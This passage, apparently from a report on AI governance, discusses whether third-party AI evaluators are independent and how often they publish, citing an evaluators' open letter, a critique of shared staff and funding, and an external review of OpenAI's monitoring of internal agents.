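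The evaluators' independence is also disputed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks evaluators to disclose their methods, their access and the terms they accepted. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share people and grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. As an example of shared people, he cites a METR board member who used to advise Transluce.

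Such ties make agreement between two evaluators weaker evidence, as copying did among antivirus products, though they don't show that any finding is wrong. Publishing full details of a test would also help, because a critic with no ties to the evaluators could then judge the methods or repeat the work.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. The OpenAI exercise suggests why a single visit isn't enough. Rein and Kaufman examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI was already changing it. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and a short public account followed on 22 October, three months after the date of the version they tested.
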